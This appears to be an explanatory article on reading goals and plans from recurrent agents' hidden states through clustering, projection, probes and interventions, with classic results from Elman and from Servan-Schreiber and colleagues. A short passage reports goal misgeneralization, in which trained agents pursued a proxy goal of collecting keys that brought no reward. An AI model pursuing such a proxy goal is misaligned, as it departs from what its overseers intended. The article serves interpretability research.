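# Clustering hidden-state activations to read goals and plans in recurrent AI agents

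## What does it mean to read a goal or a plan from a hidden state?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Such networks can predict the next word of a sentence or control an agent that moves through a maze or plays a game. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what the hidden state contains, and a list of a hundred or a thousand numbers means little to a human reader. Since the late 1980s, researchers have therefore collected many hidden states and arranged them by similarity in trees, groups or two-dimensional maps to see what a network has learned.

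We would most like to know what outcome an agent's behaviour is directed at and which steps it will take to get there. Suppose an agent's hidden states fall into one group while it looks for a key and another while it walks to a locked door. The groups may reflect two goals, but they may also reflect what the agent has in view or simply whether it is carrying a key.

### Recurrent networks

The simplest recurrent network computes its hidden state h_t at time step t from the previous hidden state and the current input x_t:

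h_t = g(W h_(t-1) + U x_t + b)

W and U are matrices of weights, b is a vector of constants, and g is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Common choices for g are tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023) uses both. Another formula, y_t = f(V h_t), turns the hidden state into an output, such as a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts W, U, V and b.

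Elman (1990) described this architecture as a simple recurrent network (SRN) in *Finding Structure in Time*. In his version, context units hold an exact copy of the hidden layer's activations and feed it back into the hidden layer at the next step. Elman is best known for training such networks to predict words, but he opens the article by naming goal-directed behaviour, planning and causation as basic problems that are hard to handle without some way of representing time.

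He also warned against thinking of the hidden state as a recording. In one experiment he trained a network with only two hidden units to predict the next bit in a stream of 3,000, where every third bit was 1 if the two before it differed and 0 if they matched. After 600 passes through the stream, the network's error fell at every third bit, the only place where prediction was possible. Its hidden state summarized the past in a way that suited the task, with one unit highly active when the recent bits were all alike and the other when they alternated.

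An SRN tends to lose old information, because every step overwrites the whole state. It is also hard to train an SRN to connect an output to an input from many steps earlier, since the error signal shrinks or explodes as it passes back through the sequence. Later designs ease both problems. A long short-term memory (LSTM) cell adds a second vector, the cell state, and a set of gates. The gates are learned values between 0 and 1 that control how much old content stays, how much new content enters and how much reaches the output. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) uses only one vector. It blends the old state with a proposed new one, r_t, and a gate z_t sets the proportions for each number: h_t = z_t r_t + (1 − z_t) h_(t-1). A convolutional LSTM arranges its state as a grid, with several numbers at each position, and updates each position from its neighbourhood, so that a place in the state can correspond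 to a place on a game board.

An LSTM passes two vectors forward, so an analyst has to decide which to examine. Muškardin and colleagues join them end to end and treat the result as a single state. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines only the cell state of an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

### Agents and memory

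An agent is a system that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that determines the next action from what it has observed and done so far. In reinforcement learning, the environment returns a number, called the reward, after each action. A training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, usually counting later rewards somewhat less.

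A policy needs no memory if the agent can always observe everything that matters, but in most environments it can't. In MiniGrid, a suite of small grid worlds that researchers often use for such experiments, the agent sees a seven-by-seven area in the direction it faces, and, as *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019) notes, it can't see through walls or closed doors. In one MiniGrid task, DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door with it and reach a target square on the other side. If the view doesn't show what the agent is carrying, the agent can see the same stretch of floor and wall before and after picking up the key, although it should search for the key in the first case and head for the door in the second. It can distinguish the two cases only by using information carried over from earlier steps.

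Ideally, a recurrent agent would carry over its belief, which is the probability of each possible state of the environment given everything the agent has observed and done. An agent that knew the belief could discard the rest of its history without losing any reward, but computing the belief exactly is usually impractical. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested whether recurrent networks learn to approximate it anyway. One test used a T-shaped maze in which a signal at the start tells the agent which way to turn at the far end of a long corridor. As the networks' performance improved, their hidden states became more informative about the belief, although they were not trained to represent it.

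### Goals and plans

A goal is an outcome that an agent's behaviour is directed at, and changing the goal would redirect the behaviour. It may differ from the outcome that was rewarded in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in a maze where only opening chests was rewarded and chests were twice as common as keys. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys brought no reward.

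Those agents ran on feedforward networks, which pass no hidden state from one step to the next, so an agent can evidently have a goal in this behavioural sense without a hidden state. A recurrent agent that has pursued one outcome throughout its training may also have its goal encoded in the weights, which are the same at every step. Comparing its hidden states would then not reveal the goal. Hidden states are a promising place to look only when the goal varies between episodes or within one.

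A plan is a representation of several future actions or states that helps determine what the agent does. The word has meant different things in this literature. Elman describes an earlier network by Michael Jordan that turned a fixed pattern, labelled a plan and supplied by the researcher, into a sequence of actions. Bush and colleagues say an agent is planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. A fixed routine that the agent stores and then carries out would count as a plan under the definition above, but it would not show planning in their sense.

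### Five things a hidden state may hold

A few steps after picking up the key, the DoorKey agent faces a blank wall, with the door behind it. Its hidden state may hold the current observation (the wall) and a record of the past (the agent has the key, and the door was three squares back). It may also hold the goal, which is the target square beyond the door. It may hold a plan, such as turning round, walking three squares, opening the door and walking through, and it may hold the next action, a left turn.

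Two of these are in the hidden state almost by construction. The observation enters through the term U x_t, and the action probabilities are a function of h_t, so a search for either would probably succeed. The other three are harder to tell apart because they change together in ordinary play. When the agent picks up the key, the record changes from "no key" to "key", the next destination changes from the key to the door, and the coming moves change too. If the hidden states formed two clean clusters, one from before the pickup and one from after, the labels "heading for the key" and "heading for the door" would fit them no better than "no key" and "key".

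The mixture comes partly from the network's architecture. In *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains*, Gumbsch, Butz and Martius (2021) point out that inputs to an ordinary recurrent network typically pass through the hidden state to reach the output, which makes it hard to separate what the agent observes now from what it remembers. They built a network that lets the input bypass the memory, and trained it with a penalty for each number in the memory that changes. In one task, an agent gains control of a robot when it reaches a certain spot. In their example run, the memory stayed constant until the agent reached that spot, and then a single number changed. The hidden states of the standard recurrent networks in their comparison were harder to interpret.

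The design of the environment matters too. In the key-and-door world of *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the observation shows whether the agent has the key, so in this version the agent doesn't need to remember it.

A researcher can distinguish memory from goal only in situations where the two differ. One way to create such a situation is to add a light that shines on the first step only, with green meaning that the agent should take the key to the door and red that it should drop the key in a box. Two agents may then both hold the key and face the same wall while their behaviour is directed at different outcomes. The difference between their hidden states also records the colour of the light, but it counts as a goal if changing it would redirect the agent. Where a researcher cannot add a light, the choice of levels can help. *Mitigating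 Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the maze of keys and chests to compare the true goal, under which keys are useful only for opening chests, with a proxy goal that values keys for themselves. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to much the same behaviour. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that followed the proxy would usually make long detours for keys it did not need.

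### Present, laid out, used

Saying that a hidden state "contains" the fact that the agent has the key can mean any of three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that the hidden states vary systematically with the fact, however intricate the relationship. Mutual information measures this as the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the T-shaped maze with a corridor of 50 squares, the belief can carry at most 6.67 bits, enough to tell 102 situations apart. Lambrechts and colleagues estimated that the best networks' hidden states held about 6.5 of those bits, and no network with fewer than 5 bits reached the maximum return. The hidden states also held a lot of irrelevant information. When the researchers added four quantities that drifted at random and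 had no bearing on the treasure, the information about them declined during training but still exceeded the information about the maze.

Saying that a hidden state contains certain information is an especially weak claim when the information is about a plan. In a deterministic environment, if an agent always takes its top-rated action, its future depends only on the present situation and its policy. A powerful enough decoder could therefore compute the agent's next ten moves from a hidden state that contained only a map.

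A stronger claim is that the information is laid out so that a given readout finds it, where a readout is any procedure that turns hidden states into something a person can interpret. *DirectProbe* (2021) points out that a simple linear classifier may work best on one representation while another needs a network with a curved decision boundary. Clustering needs yet another layout. If the states with the key and the states without it form two long, narrow strips side by side, a straight line between the strips separates them perfectly, but a method that groups nearby points may cut across both strips and put the left-hand ends together. Muškardin and colleagues note that linear separability does not imply well-defined clusters. If a few numbers in the DoorKey agent's state record the key and a hundred others track the agent's position, the states that look similar will mostly be those with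 similar positions, and the key will be hard to see in any tree or map even though the state records it.

The strongest claim is that the network uses the information, so that its behaviour would differ if the information did. This does not follow from the other two claims. One reason, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers* that early studies largely took it for granted that the network used the information.

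### What each method can establish

An unsupervised readout, such as clustering or projection to a map, takes hidden states without labels and can show that they form groups or gradients that nobody specified in advance. A person then has to decide what the groups mean by checking what the agent was doing. The readout also does not show whether the network's behaviour depends on them.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from labeled hidden states. If it succeeds on new examples, then a classifier of that kind can decode the property, but the network itself may not use it. A probe can also only test for properties that someone has thought to label.

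An intervention changes the hidden state while the network runs, to test whether the behaviour changes as an interpretation predicts. If it does, the altered part of the state contributes to the behaviour. If nothing changes, the network may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy or produce the same result in another way.

A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability for each label. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more complex one may compute the property itself. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a network with random weights to whatever algorithm the researcher has in mind. One of several safeguards is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. Belinkov reports that linear probes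 tend to do much worse on random labels, while nonlinear probes tend to do only slightly worse. Bush and colleagues used another safeguard that suits plans particularly well, training the same kind of probe on the raw observation. If that probe predicted the agent's future moves just as well, researchers would learn little about the agent from the hidden-state probe's success.

Two common interventions are erasure and patching. Erasure removes a direction from the state. If w is the direction that a probe uses to detect the key, the researcher replaces h with h − ((h·w)/(w·w)) w, so that the probe's output no longer depends on the state, and then watches what the agent does. Patching copies the component along w from a run in which the agent has the key into a run in which it does not. Either edit may leave some of the information behind or disturb something else. Results from language models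 are also mixed. In work that Belinkov reviews, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's states and improved its performance on verb agreement, which suggests that the model used the information the probe decoded. Elazar and colleagues found that removing properties that probes could decode well did not necessarily make the model's predictions much worse.

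Even a successful patch can leave the interpretation open. Suppose we patch the DoorKey agent's state while its pocket is empty, and it walks straight to the locked door. The patched component clearly matters, but it could represent either "the key is in the pocket" or "go to the door", since both predict the same walk. The version with the light can distinguish between them. After a red light, the agent should go to the box if the patch made its state register a key it doesn't have, but to the door if the patch made the door its goal.

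## How do clustering and projection turn activations into a picture?

In 1990 Elman trained an SRN with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in a stream of two- and three-word sentences generated from a 29-word vocabulary. To see how the network represented the words, he froze its weights, ran the whole stream through it again, and saved the hidden state at every word, which gave him about 27,500 vectors. He then averaged each word's vectors and grouped the 29 averages by similarity.

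Researchers still begin by freezing the weights, because the numbers in a hidden state have no fixed meaning while training is changing the network. To interpret the groups later, they also need a log of what the agent saw, where it was and what it did at every step. The choice of episodes matters too, because later analysis can't separate variables that always change together in those episodes.

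Averaging reduces the number of pairs to compare from about 378 million among 27,500 vectors to 406 among 29 averages. It also discards whatever varied within each group, and Elman noted that it can make words look similar even in a network that has learned nothing. For example, if an agent sometimes crossed a maze square on its way to the key and sometimes on its way to the door, averaging all the hidden states recorded on that square would hide the difference.

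### Merging states into a tree

Imagine an agent whose hidden state has only two numbers. The first is 0 when the agent is on the left of a room and 3 when it is on the right. The second is 0 when its goal is the key and 1 when its goal is the door. That gives four hidden states: (0,0), (0,1), (3,0) and (3,1).

Hierarchical clustering starts with each state in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one remains. Closeness is usually measured by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two states. The two states on the left are 1 apart, as are the two on the right, so these pairs merge first. The distance from a state on the left to one on the right is either 3 or 3.16, and a rule called the linkage turns these distances into a single distance between the two groups.

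Gagolewski, Cena and colleagues (2023) give formulas for the common linkages in *Hierarchical Clustering with OWA-based Linkages, the Lance–Williams Formula, and Dendrogram Inversions*. The table below uses a shorter equivalent of their Ward formula. In the table, n_U and n_V are the numbers of states in groups U and V, m_U and m_V are the groups' averages, and d is Euclidean distance.

| Linkage | Distance between groups U and V | Height of the final merge |
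|---|---|---|
| Single | smallest d(u, v) | 3 |
| Complete | largest d(u, v) | 3.16 |
| Average | (1 / (n_U n_V)) Σ d(u, v) | 3.08 |
| Ward | (2 n_U n_V / (n_U + n_V)) d(m_U, m_V)² | 18 |

Ward linkage measures how much a merger would increase the total squared distance between the states and their group's centre. Its height of 18 is twice that increase, so it is on a different scale from the other heights.

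All four linkages build the same tree here, but they can build very different trees on real data. Single linkage needs only one close pair of states to join two groups, so it can follow a long, curved strip of states, but a few stray states between two strips are enough to join them. If a network's state changes only a little at each step, single linkage may put a whole episode in one cluster. Complete and Ward linkage favour compact groups and tend to split a long strip.

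The linkage also limits the choice of distance. Single, complete and average linkage work with any distance, as *Data Aggregation for Hierarchical Clustering* (2023) explains, while Ward linkage requires squared Euclidean distances. Cosine distance, a common alternative, compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, so it would fail on the toy agent, where (0,0) has no direction.

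A dendrogram draws each merge as a bracket at a height equal to the distance between the two groups. The order of the leaves carries no information, because the two branches under any bracket can swap places. A tree with 29 leaves has 28 brackets, so it can be drawn in about 268 million equally correct ways, and two leaves that are side by side in one drawing need not be similar. Some linkages also make trees hard to read by placing a later merge below an earlier one. This can happen with centroid linkage, which uses only the distance between the groups' averages. If three states form a triangle with sides of length 1, two of them merge at height 1, but their average is only 0.87 from the third, so the second merge is drawn at 0.87. Gagolewski and colleagues show such inversions in a tree built from the iris data.

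The researcher cuts the tree at some height to get separate groups. In the toy example, any cut between 1 and 3.08 leaves one group for each position.

### Checking the tree

A tree can rarely reproduce every distance. With average linkage, (0,0) joins both (3,0) and (3,1) at height 3.08, although the true distances are 3 and 3.16. The standard measure of this loss is the cophenetic correlation, which *mdendro* (2023), a description of a clustering package, credits to Sokal and Rohlf (1962). If d_ij is the original distance between states i and j, and c_ij is the height at which they first join, it is the ordinary correlation between the two across all pairs:

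r = Σ (d_ij − mean d)(c_ij − mean c) / √[Σ (d_ij − mean d)² · Σ (c_ij − mean c)²]

The toy tree scores 0.998. In a comparison in *Versatile linkage* (2019), average linkage and closely related methods scored best on this measure, but the score depends partly on how a linkage computes heights. *Reliable Agglomerative Clustering* (2019) notes that single and Ward linkage may build the same tree but get very different correlations, and that the measure does not account for elongated shapes.

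Hierarchical clustering returns a complete tree for any data, so even a tree that fits the distances well may contain meaningless groups. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) gives an example in which Ward linkage divides a single bell-shaped cloud of points into two clusters. An ordinary significance test on the two halves does not help, because the algorithm has already separated dissimilar points. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) report that such tests find differences far too often, even when researchers define the groups with one data set and test them on another.

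The algorithm also never reverses a merge, so a small change in the data can alter every merge that follows. Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2025), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, propose a version that chooses each merge at random, picking a pair of groups M with probability proportional to exp(−d(M)/τ), where d(M) is the distance between the groups. Close pairs are likely but not certain to merge, and with a small τ the method behaves like the usual algorithm. Because the probabilities are known, researchers can calculate a p-value for each merge that accounts for all the merges before it. In 100 runs on 30 points from two true clusters, the method's most common estimate was two clusters. The calculation assumes that the points are independent, but successive hidden states from one episode are not, so it would suit an agent better with only one state from each episode.

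### K-means and density-based clustering

K-means produces a fixed number of groups, k, without a tree. It looks for k centres that minimize the sum of squared errors, meaning the squared distance from each state to its nearest centre:

SSE = Σ_x min_c ‖x − c‖²

The standard algorithm starts from k provisional centres. It assigns every state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. For a large collection of states, this is much faster than building a tree, but it may stop at a grouping that isn't the best one. Suppose we ask for two groups in the toy example and start with centres at (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 1). The two states with the key as goal are nearest the first centre, and the two with the door are nearest the second. Each centre is already the average of its states, so the algorithm stops with an error of 9, although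 grouping by position would give an error of 1. Researchers therefore run k-means from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest error.

K-means draws straight boundaries between neighbouring groups. Muškardin and colleagues also applied three density-based methods, which can find groups of any shape. DBSCAN forms a group wherever enough states lie within a chosen radius of one another, and it joins groups that touch. OPTICS works similarly but is less sensitive to the radius. Mean shift moves provisional centres towards the places where states are densest. None of these methods needs k, but each has settings that affect how many groups it finds. In the toy example, if one neighbour is enough to form a group, DBSCAN finds the two positions with a radius of 1.5 but puts all four states in one group with a radius of 3.

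### Choosing and naming the groups

A common way to choose k is to plot the error against k and look for an "elbow", where the curve stops falling steeply. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, argues against this method because the axes have unrelated units and stretching either one can move the elbow. In his tests, the curve looked much the same for three clear clusters as for points spread evenly over a square. Every automatic elbow detector he tried found several clusters in the evenly spread points.

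The silhouette score is one of the alternatives. For a given state, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and it runs from −1 to 1. Grouping the toy states by position gives an average of 0.68, while grouping them by goal gives −0.31. The silhouette needs at least two groups to compare, so it can't reveal that there is only one. It led Schubert to three groups in a single bell-shaped cloud, and to 21 in data he had generated from 25 overlapping blobs. The variance ratio criterion, which compares the spread between groups with the spread inside them, found all 25. The gap statistic compares the error with what structureless data would give. It recognized the single cloud but found up to 21 groups in the evenly spread points.

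A researcher can also choose k based on what the groups are for. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, used k-means to turn a network's hidden states into symbols and built a small probabilistic model from the resulting sequences. They chose k by balancing how accurately the model imitated the network against the model's size. A k that gives a good imitation may still produce too many groups for a person to interpret.

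The researcher then has to name the groups, usually by checking the log for what their members have in common. In an example from Dong and colleagues, removing common words reduced a favourable film review to nine words. With k set to 2, the hidden states for "film", "rival" and "live" fell into one cluster, and those for the other six words, beginning with "fine", fell into the other. Judging from this review alone, "praise" and "later in the text" fit the second cluster equally well. The researcher could choose between these names only by looking at reviews that open with praise and then become negative.

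### Principal component analysis and multidimensional scaling

Clustering sorts states into groups, and projection gives each state a position on a plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the states vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. A PCA plot usually shows the first two. In the toy example, the position number has a variance of 2.25 and the goal number 0.25, so the first component is position and carries 90% of the variance. A plot of that component alone would put the two states on the left at the same point, so it would not show the goal.

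Dropping components in PCA can shrink the distances between states but can't increase them, so a gap in a PCA plot is a real gap in the hidden states. States that overlap in the plot may still differ in a component it leaves out.

Multidimensional scaling works from a table of distances, which need not be Euclidean, and looks for positions y_i on the map that reproduce them. One version minimizes

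Σ (d_ij − ‖y_i − y_j‖)²

over all pairs. Another, classical scaling, gives the same picture as PCA when the distances are Euclidean. The errors are inevitable in most cases. Four states that are all equally far apart form a tetrahedron, and no flat map can keep all six distances equal. Since a large distance can contribute a large error, the method tends to preserve the overall layout at the expense of fine detail.

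### t-SNE

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, gives up on reproducing distances and tries to keep neighbours together. For each state x_i, it converts the distances to all other states into probabilities:

p_(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_(k≠i) exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

A setting called the perplexity determines roughly how many neighbours each point has, and the algorithm adjusts each σ_i to match it. It then averages p_(j|i) and p_(i|j) and rescales the result to get a probability p_ij for each pair. On the map, the corresponding probability q_ij is proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²). The algorithm moves the points to reduce Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij), which is large when neighbours in the original space are far apart on the map.

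Separate clusters on a t-SNE plot don't always come from separate clusters in the data. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the data. But Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that any t-SNE plot, however cleanly divided, could also have come from data with almost no separation.

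Their proof starts from the formula for p_(j|i), where adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels. Suppose two groups of states are 1 apart internally and 10 apart from each other, which gives a silhouette of 0.9. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance changes these distances to 100.005 and 100.499 and lowers the silhouette to about 0.005, yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same map. Data with the enlarged distances may need nearly as many dimensions as there are points, so a given set of hidden states may have no exact counterpart of this kind. However, independent noise in many units has a similar effect, since it adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that this can also help, because the map may show real groups that the noise would otherwise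 hide.

Clusters can disappear from a t-SNE map too. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the groups correctly. They then added one point at the average of the other 400. It became the nearest neighbour of most of them, and the two clusters vanished from the t-SNE map, while a PCA plot hardly changed.

t-SNE can also hide outliers. In a set of 5,050 financial records that included 50 frauds, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other records, while t-SNE mixed them in. A t-SNE map could likewise hide the few steps at which an agent switches goals.

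### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced uniform manifold approximation and projection in *UMAP* (2018). The method links each state to a chosen number of nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight:

w_(j|i) = exp(−max(0, d(x_i, x_j) − ρ_i) / σ_i)

Here ρ_i is the distance from x_i to its nearest neighbour, and σ_i adjusts the scale to the local density. The algorithm then arranges the points on a map by pulling strongly linked points together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart. The inventors warn that the axes have no meaning, that the method favours local over global structure, and that it can find patterns in noise, especially in small samples.

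The formula links every point at full weight to its nearest neighbour, however far away that neighbour is, so isolated points tend to end up inside groups. In *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022), this happened even when the data and the map both had two dimensions, so no compression was needed.

Both t-SNE and UMAP can create false clusters. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) describes how their maps can make overlapping groups look more distinct than they are, and can show small clumps in arbitrary places when the data has no clusters. It proposes scores that flag the points where a map is likely to have distorted the data in these ways.

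Real clusters can also end up in the wrong place on the map. *ClusterGraph* (2024) compares a UMAP map with distances in the original ten-dimensional data. One group in the corner of the map was not an outlier in the data, while another near the middle was much further away than it looked. UMAP also uses random numbers, so the arrangement can vary between runs. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), one map placed points of one class between the parts of another, and a second map with the same settings did not.

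These errors matter most when researchers run a clustering algorithm on the map instead of the original vectors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) tried both on the features inside a network that decodes radio signals. Clustering after UMAP gave 1,176 groups with no clear physical meaning, while clustering without UMAP gave 139 groups that were easier to interpret, including some for particularly strong or weak signals. It is safer to cluster the hidden states themselves and use the map only to display the result.

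Varying the settings removes some artefacts. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped 260,000 vectors computed from a language model, tried neighbourhood sizes from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed any pattern that did not appear at every size. This test is demanding, but a distortion common to all the settings would pass it.

### Changing the scale changes the picture

Even a faithful picture depends on the scale of each number in the hidden state. If we multiply the toy agent's goal number by 4, the four states become (0,0), (0,4), (3,0) and (3,4). Two states with the same goal are still 3 apart, but two with the same position are now 4 apart, so the tree groups states by goal first instead of by position.

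| | Original states | Goal number multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First merges (average linkage) | same position, at 1 | same goal, at 3 |
| Final merge | 3.08 | 4.5 |
| First principal component | position, 90% of variance | goal, 64% of variance |
| Silhouette when grouped by position | 0.68 | 0 |
| Silhouette when grouped by goal | −0.31 | 0.33 |
| Cophenetic correlation | 0.998 | 0.87 |

The agent's behaviour need not change. Suppose it heads for the door whenever the score y = 2g is greater than 1, where g is the goal number. Once g is four times as large, changing the output weight from 2 to 0.5 keeps the score the same. Position doesn't affect this choice in either network, but it forms the top split of the first tree because it varies most.

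In a recurrent network the goal number also feeds into the next hidden state, so those weights have to change as well. With ReLU units, we can always multiply the unit's incoming weights and bias by 4 and divide its outgoing weights by 4, and the network will produce the same outputs at every step. With tanh units, whose range is fixed, this rescaling is not exact, but the numbers that vary most still may not be the ones that affect the action most.

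Researchers often divide each number by its standard deviation before clustering, which removes the arbitrary scales. This puts the four toy states at the corners of a square. The first merges are then tied, so how the software breaks ties determines whether the tree splits by position or by goal. In a larger network, this step also magnifies units that hardly vary and may contain mostly noise.

Another option is to compare states by the outputs they produce, counting a difference only to the extent that it changes the agent's action scores. Rescaling a unit and its weights would then not affect the comparison. But this measure would treat two states as identical if they produced the same action scores now, even if one contained a memory that would send the agent to a different place ten steps later.

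## What have these methods shown in sequence models?

Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg did an early cluster analysis of a trained network on NETtalk, which they built in 1987 to turn English spelling into speech sounds. They clustered its hidden-unit activations and found that the vowels separated from the consonants. NETtalk was a feedforward network that received a window of neighbouring letters all at once, so its activations depended only on that window. The hidden state of a simple recurrent network (SRN) can depend on anything earlier in the sequence, so a cluster may reflect the current input, a much earlier one, or both.

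### Nouns, verbs and an invented word

Elman trained his word-predicting SRN on 10,000 sentences such as "woman smash plate", joined end to end with no markers between them. Each word's code was a string of 31 bits with a single 1, so all the codes were equally different and carried no information about grammar or meaning. After six passes through the stream, Elman compared the network's outputs with how often each word followed a given sentence opening. The average cosine between the two was 0.92, a close match (1 would mean identical proportions).

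The tree of 29 averaged states divided into nouns and verbs. The verb branch separated verbs that need a direct object, verbs that can take one, and verbs that never do. The noun branch divided into animate and inanimate things, the animate nouns into people and animals, and the animals into large and small ones. Edible and breakable things had their own branches.

All of this came from word order. In Elman's sentence templates, for instance, only creatures such as dragons and monsters ate people, which distinguished them from cats and mice. The network had no information about what a dragon is, and Elman supplied the category names, such as "animate" and "large animal".

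He then tested the trained network with an invented word, "zog". He gave it a new code, put it wherever "man" would have appeared in another 10,000 sentences, and ran these through the network once without further training. In the new tree, "zog" had the same position relative to the other words as "man" had before. The network had learned nothing about this code, so the position of "zog" must have come from the words before it. The network evidently carries expectations from one word to the next, but the result also means that a word's averaged state partly reflects the words that usually precede it.

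To check that averaging had not created the categories, Elman also clustered every occurrence separately. The tree had more than 27,000 leaves and was too large to print, but he reports that no occurrence of any word fell into another word's branch. He printed the branches for some occurrences of "boy" and "girl". With some exceptions, occurrences at the start of a sentence grouped together, and so did those at the end, which divided further according to the preceding words. The branches for the two words were arranged in much the same way.

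The current word determined the large divisions in this tree, and the network's memory of earlier words appeared only in the smallest ones. An agent's goal might also appear only in small splits within the main branches, as it did for the toy agent whose states divided first by position.

### Paths through embedded clauses

A tree also discards the order of the states, as Elman pointed out at the end of the 1990 article. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) recovered this order by following the hidden state from word to word along its principal components. The sentences now contained relative clauses, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats". To predict "feed" rather than "feeds", the network has to retain the information that the main subject is plural while it processes a clause with a singular subject.

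The network had 70 units in its main hidden layer. In pilot work, Elman found that such a network could not learn the task if it was trained on the full range of sentences from the start. It succeeded when he began with simple sentences and raised the share of sentences with relative clauses in stages to 75%. After "boys who Mary chases", the trained network correctly predicted a verb, although "chases" is normally followed by a noun.

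The second principal component tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. For "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys", the paths along this component differed slightly at the first word and came together once the verb arrived. Elman also tried "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had occurred in training. Their paths stayed apart throughout the relative clause and met at the main verb, after which the network no longer needed the subject's number. We might expect a similar pattern from a goal, which should also persist while the inputs change and then affect a later choice.

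Components 1 and 11 together showed how clauses were embedded. A main clause followed a characteristic path from subject to verb to object. A relative clause followed much the same path, shifted to one side, and a clause nested inside it was shifted further. The shift became unreliable after about three levels of embedding.

A standard plot of the first two components would not have shown this pattern. Elman had to search for it, and 70 components can be paired in 2,415 ways, so one pair might look orderly by chance. He reports that the pattern held for all sentences with the same grammatical form, which partly addresses this concern. But he did not test whether moving a state along the second component changed the predicted verb from singular to plural.

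A cluster tree of the same states would probably have separated nouns from verbs and might have put singular and plural subjects on different small branches. But it could not have shown a difference that lasts through one clause and then disappears.

### A grammar with known nodes

Elman's noun and verb branches are hard to judge as right or wrong because words can be classified in many ways. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) used sequences whose structure was known exactly. They came from a grammar that Reber had used in an experiment on artificial grammar learning, drawn as a diagram of six nodes connected by arrows. Each arrow carries one of five letters, and following the arrows spells out a string such as TXS or PTVV. Every letter appears on two arrows, so the current letter alone does not determine what can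 follow. After TX, the next letter is S or X, but after TXX it is T or V.

The SRN had only three hidden units. It learned to predict the next letter by training on 60,000 strings of 3 to 30 letters. The researchers then gave it 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% followed the grammar, and counted a string as accepted if the network predicted each of its letters with an activation above 0.3. The network accepted all the grammatical strings and rejected all the others. It also correctly predicted which letters could come next throughout strings of more than 100 letters.

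The cluster tree grouped the network's hidden states by grammar node, whichever letter had just arrived. Within each group, finer branches separated states by the path taken to the node, which an ordinary finite-state machine does not record. At the last node, where the string can only end, strings ending in VV, PS and SXS had separate branches, although the difference was irrelevant to the prediction.

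Information about the path matters when the task depends on it. In another experiment, the researchers limited the strings to eight letters and trained a network with 15 hidden units on a small set of them. The two strings in the table below end on the same arrow of the diagram, but the second is one letter longer, and continuing it with P would exceed the limit.

| String so far | Activation of P | Activation of V |
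|---|---|---|
| TSSXXV | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| TSSSXXV | 0.02 | 0.97 |

A researcher who used one cluster for each node would have put these two states together and missed the difference that determined the prediction.

Even with the original strings, the match between clusters and nodes depended on the size of the network. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, describe such a match as the exception rather than the rule. In a network with 15 hidden units, only two nodes seemed to have a single cluster each. Three others had several, depending on which arrow led to the node, yet the network still recognized strings perfectly. Some networks with three hidden units had too few to clearly separate two nodes that allow the same next letters. They developed almost identical states for both nodes and then confused the first X in a string with the second.

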